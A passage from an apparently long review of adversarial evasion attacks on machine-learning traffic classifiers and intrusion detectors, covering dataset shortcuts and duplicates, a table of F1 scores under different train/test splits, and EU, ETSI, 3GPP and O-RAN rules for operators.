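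*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes blind changes to traffic, which need neither queries nor knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks on intrusion detection. NetMasquerade's results support this, since random delays and added packets alone got malicious traffic past the detectors about half the time.

Attackers may not need gradients to evade a classifier. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) argues that an attacker could make random changes, keep whichever work best and repeat. Gradients mainly save time by identifying the changes that matter. For traffic classifiers, Jin and Apostolaki want operators to prepare for the worst case even if no current attacker could achieve it.

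Both sides can be right, because they address different questions. A white-box test estimates the worst case, but an operator deciding what to fix first would need to know what easy attacks can achieve. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. They say they can't yet prove an answer to the question in their title.

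### What the old datasets measure

Without operational evidence, the case for the threat depends on laboratory success rates, which depend on the recorded traffic used. ISCXVPN2016, published by a Canadian university in 2016, remains one of the most popular collections. *FlowCLIP* (2026) reports that 98.9% of the collection's traffic is unencrypted, which makes it an odd test for encrypted-traffic classifiers. *Matched-View Cross-Domain Evaluation of WireGuard VPN Traffic Classification Using Early-Flow Fingerprints* (2026) notes that the collection's creators recorded VPN and ordinary traffic in separate sessions. A classifier could tell the two apart by other differences between the sessions, such as congestion.

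Researchers call such a coincidence a shortcut. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) examined ISCXVPN2016 for identifiers that occur in the flows of only one application, and *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) developed a method to search datasets for shortcuts. A model that uses them scores well in testing but may fail on another network.

In *Shortcut in Generalization*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters by splitting flows into training and test sets in two ways. They first split the flows at random, then put all flows started by the same device in the same set so that the model couldn't benefit from recognising a device. YaTC and NetMamba are large pretrained models that work on the bytes of a flow's first five packets, and LinearSVC is a simple linear classifier. USTC-TFC is a collection of malware and ordinary traffic. The table gives F1 scores averaged over the classes.

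| Model | ISCXVPN, random | ISCXVPN, new devices | USTC-TFC, random | USTC-TFC, new devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinearSVC | 50.2% | 18.9% | 97.8% | 74.1% |
| YaTC | 78.3% | 23.2% | 99.1% | 75.2% |
| NetMamba | 72.6% | 23.6% | 98.7% | 75.4% |

On ISCXVPN, the pretrained models' large lead over the simple classifier shrank to less than five points. Some of the fall may come from the dataset's small number of devices, because separating them between the training and test sets can leave a class with little training data. But in a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues varied how many source addresses appeared in both sets. Sharing all the addresses instead of none raised accuracy by 32 to 33 points when the models could read addresses and other identifiers, but by only about 8 points when they couldn't.

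They also caution against a common way of finding shortcuts. If a researcher blanks out the addresses only in the test data, the model may fail just because the input differs from its training data. YaTC and NetMamba lost 11 to 13 points this way and recovered nearly all of them when the training data had blank addresses too.

Most of the attacks in the preceding sections concern sizes and timing, so duplicates are more of a problem for them than shortcuts in addresses. In *When Simple Model Just Works*, a 2025 critique, Jeřábek and colleagues found that more than half of the samples were redundant in most of the 12 datasets they examined. The redundant samples had identical packet sequences, which often appeared in both training and test data.

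Such flaws can raise or lower a reported attack success rate. A model that has memorised exact sequences may fail as soon as the attacker pads one packet, which makes the attack look more effective than it would against a model that had learned general patterns. Timing shortcuts could have the same effect. Maarouf and colleagues used ISCXVPN2016 to attack models that relied only on duration and timing gaps, and a small delay might only have hidden which session a flow came from.

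A shortcut that the attacker can't change has the opposite effect. Suppose a model recognises 60% of the test flows by server address and 40% by packet sizes. If padding misleads it on 80% of the second group and none of the first, the attack's reported success rate is 32%. On a network with unfamiliar addresses, if the model had to use packet sizes for every flow, padding might mislead it 80% of the time.

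The Milan data behind the attack on capacity forecasters have other problems. They date from 2013, when phones carried far less video and nobody had a 5G connection. The attack changed the load by 10% of the peak, which takes many more devices on a busy modern cell than it would have then, so the results probably make the attack look easier than it is now. It is hard to tell whether the attack would also do less damage, because less predictable traffic would worsen both the attacker's forecasts and the operator's. SLA violations under attack were more than twice as common in the Milan data as in the newer ITU data, so the headline figure depends heavily on the dataset.

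*FlowCLIP* uses a better recording, CESNET-QUIC22, which covers about 153 million flows from a month on an internet provider's backbone. For each flow, it includes the sizes and directions of up to 30 packets and the time gaps between them. NetGuise alters the same window of packets, so researchers could repeat such attacks on traffic from a real provider.

### What law and standards ask of operators

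The EU's AI Act addresses evasion by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts to manipulate them, with measures that include, where appropriate, protection against inputs designed to make the model err. The high-risk systems listed in Annex III include any AI system intended as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, which includes public telecom networks.

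The EU AI Act's preamble describes safety components as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of infrastructure or people's health, safety and property, and it excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. A classifier that sorts flows into queues probably doesn't fit that description, and an intrusion detection system is probably excluded. The duties for covered systems were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the rest. Whether or not the Act applies, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, NIS2, requires operators to manage risks to their networks, but it doesn't specify tests for learned models.

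Standards bodies have mostly concentrated on who may access the model and its data. ETSI, the European telecom standards body, published baseline security requirements for AI systems in 2025 as TS 104 223, which calls for threat modelling and for security testing before release. An earlier ETSI report, GR SAI 005, reviews countermeasures against evasion but sets no requirements. TS 33.501, from the mobile standards body 3GPP, controls which network functions may obtain analytics and trained models. This makes it harder to steal a model and practise attacks on it, but doesn't stop a subscriber from padding packets, because those packets are legitimate traffic.

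The O-RAN Alliance's security specifications have a similar limit. Strict access control would stop a malicious xApp from overwriting measurements in the controller's database, as in the interference experiments, but it wouldn't stop the cell in the APATE attack from reporting false numbers, because that cell is authorized to send reports.

Habler and colleagues, one of whom worked at Deutsche Telekom, offer a more direct method, though it isn't a standard. They list possible attackers and the access each attack needs. An operator can use this list to rank the threats to a particular application, then choose countermeasures for the most serious.
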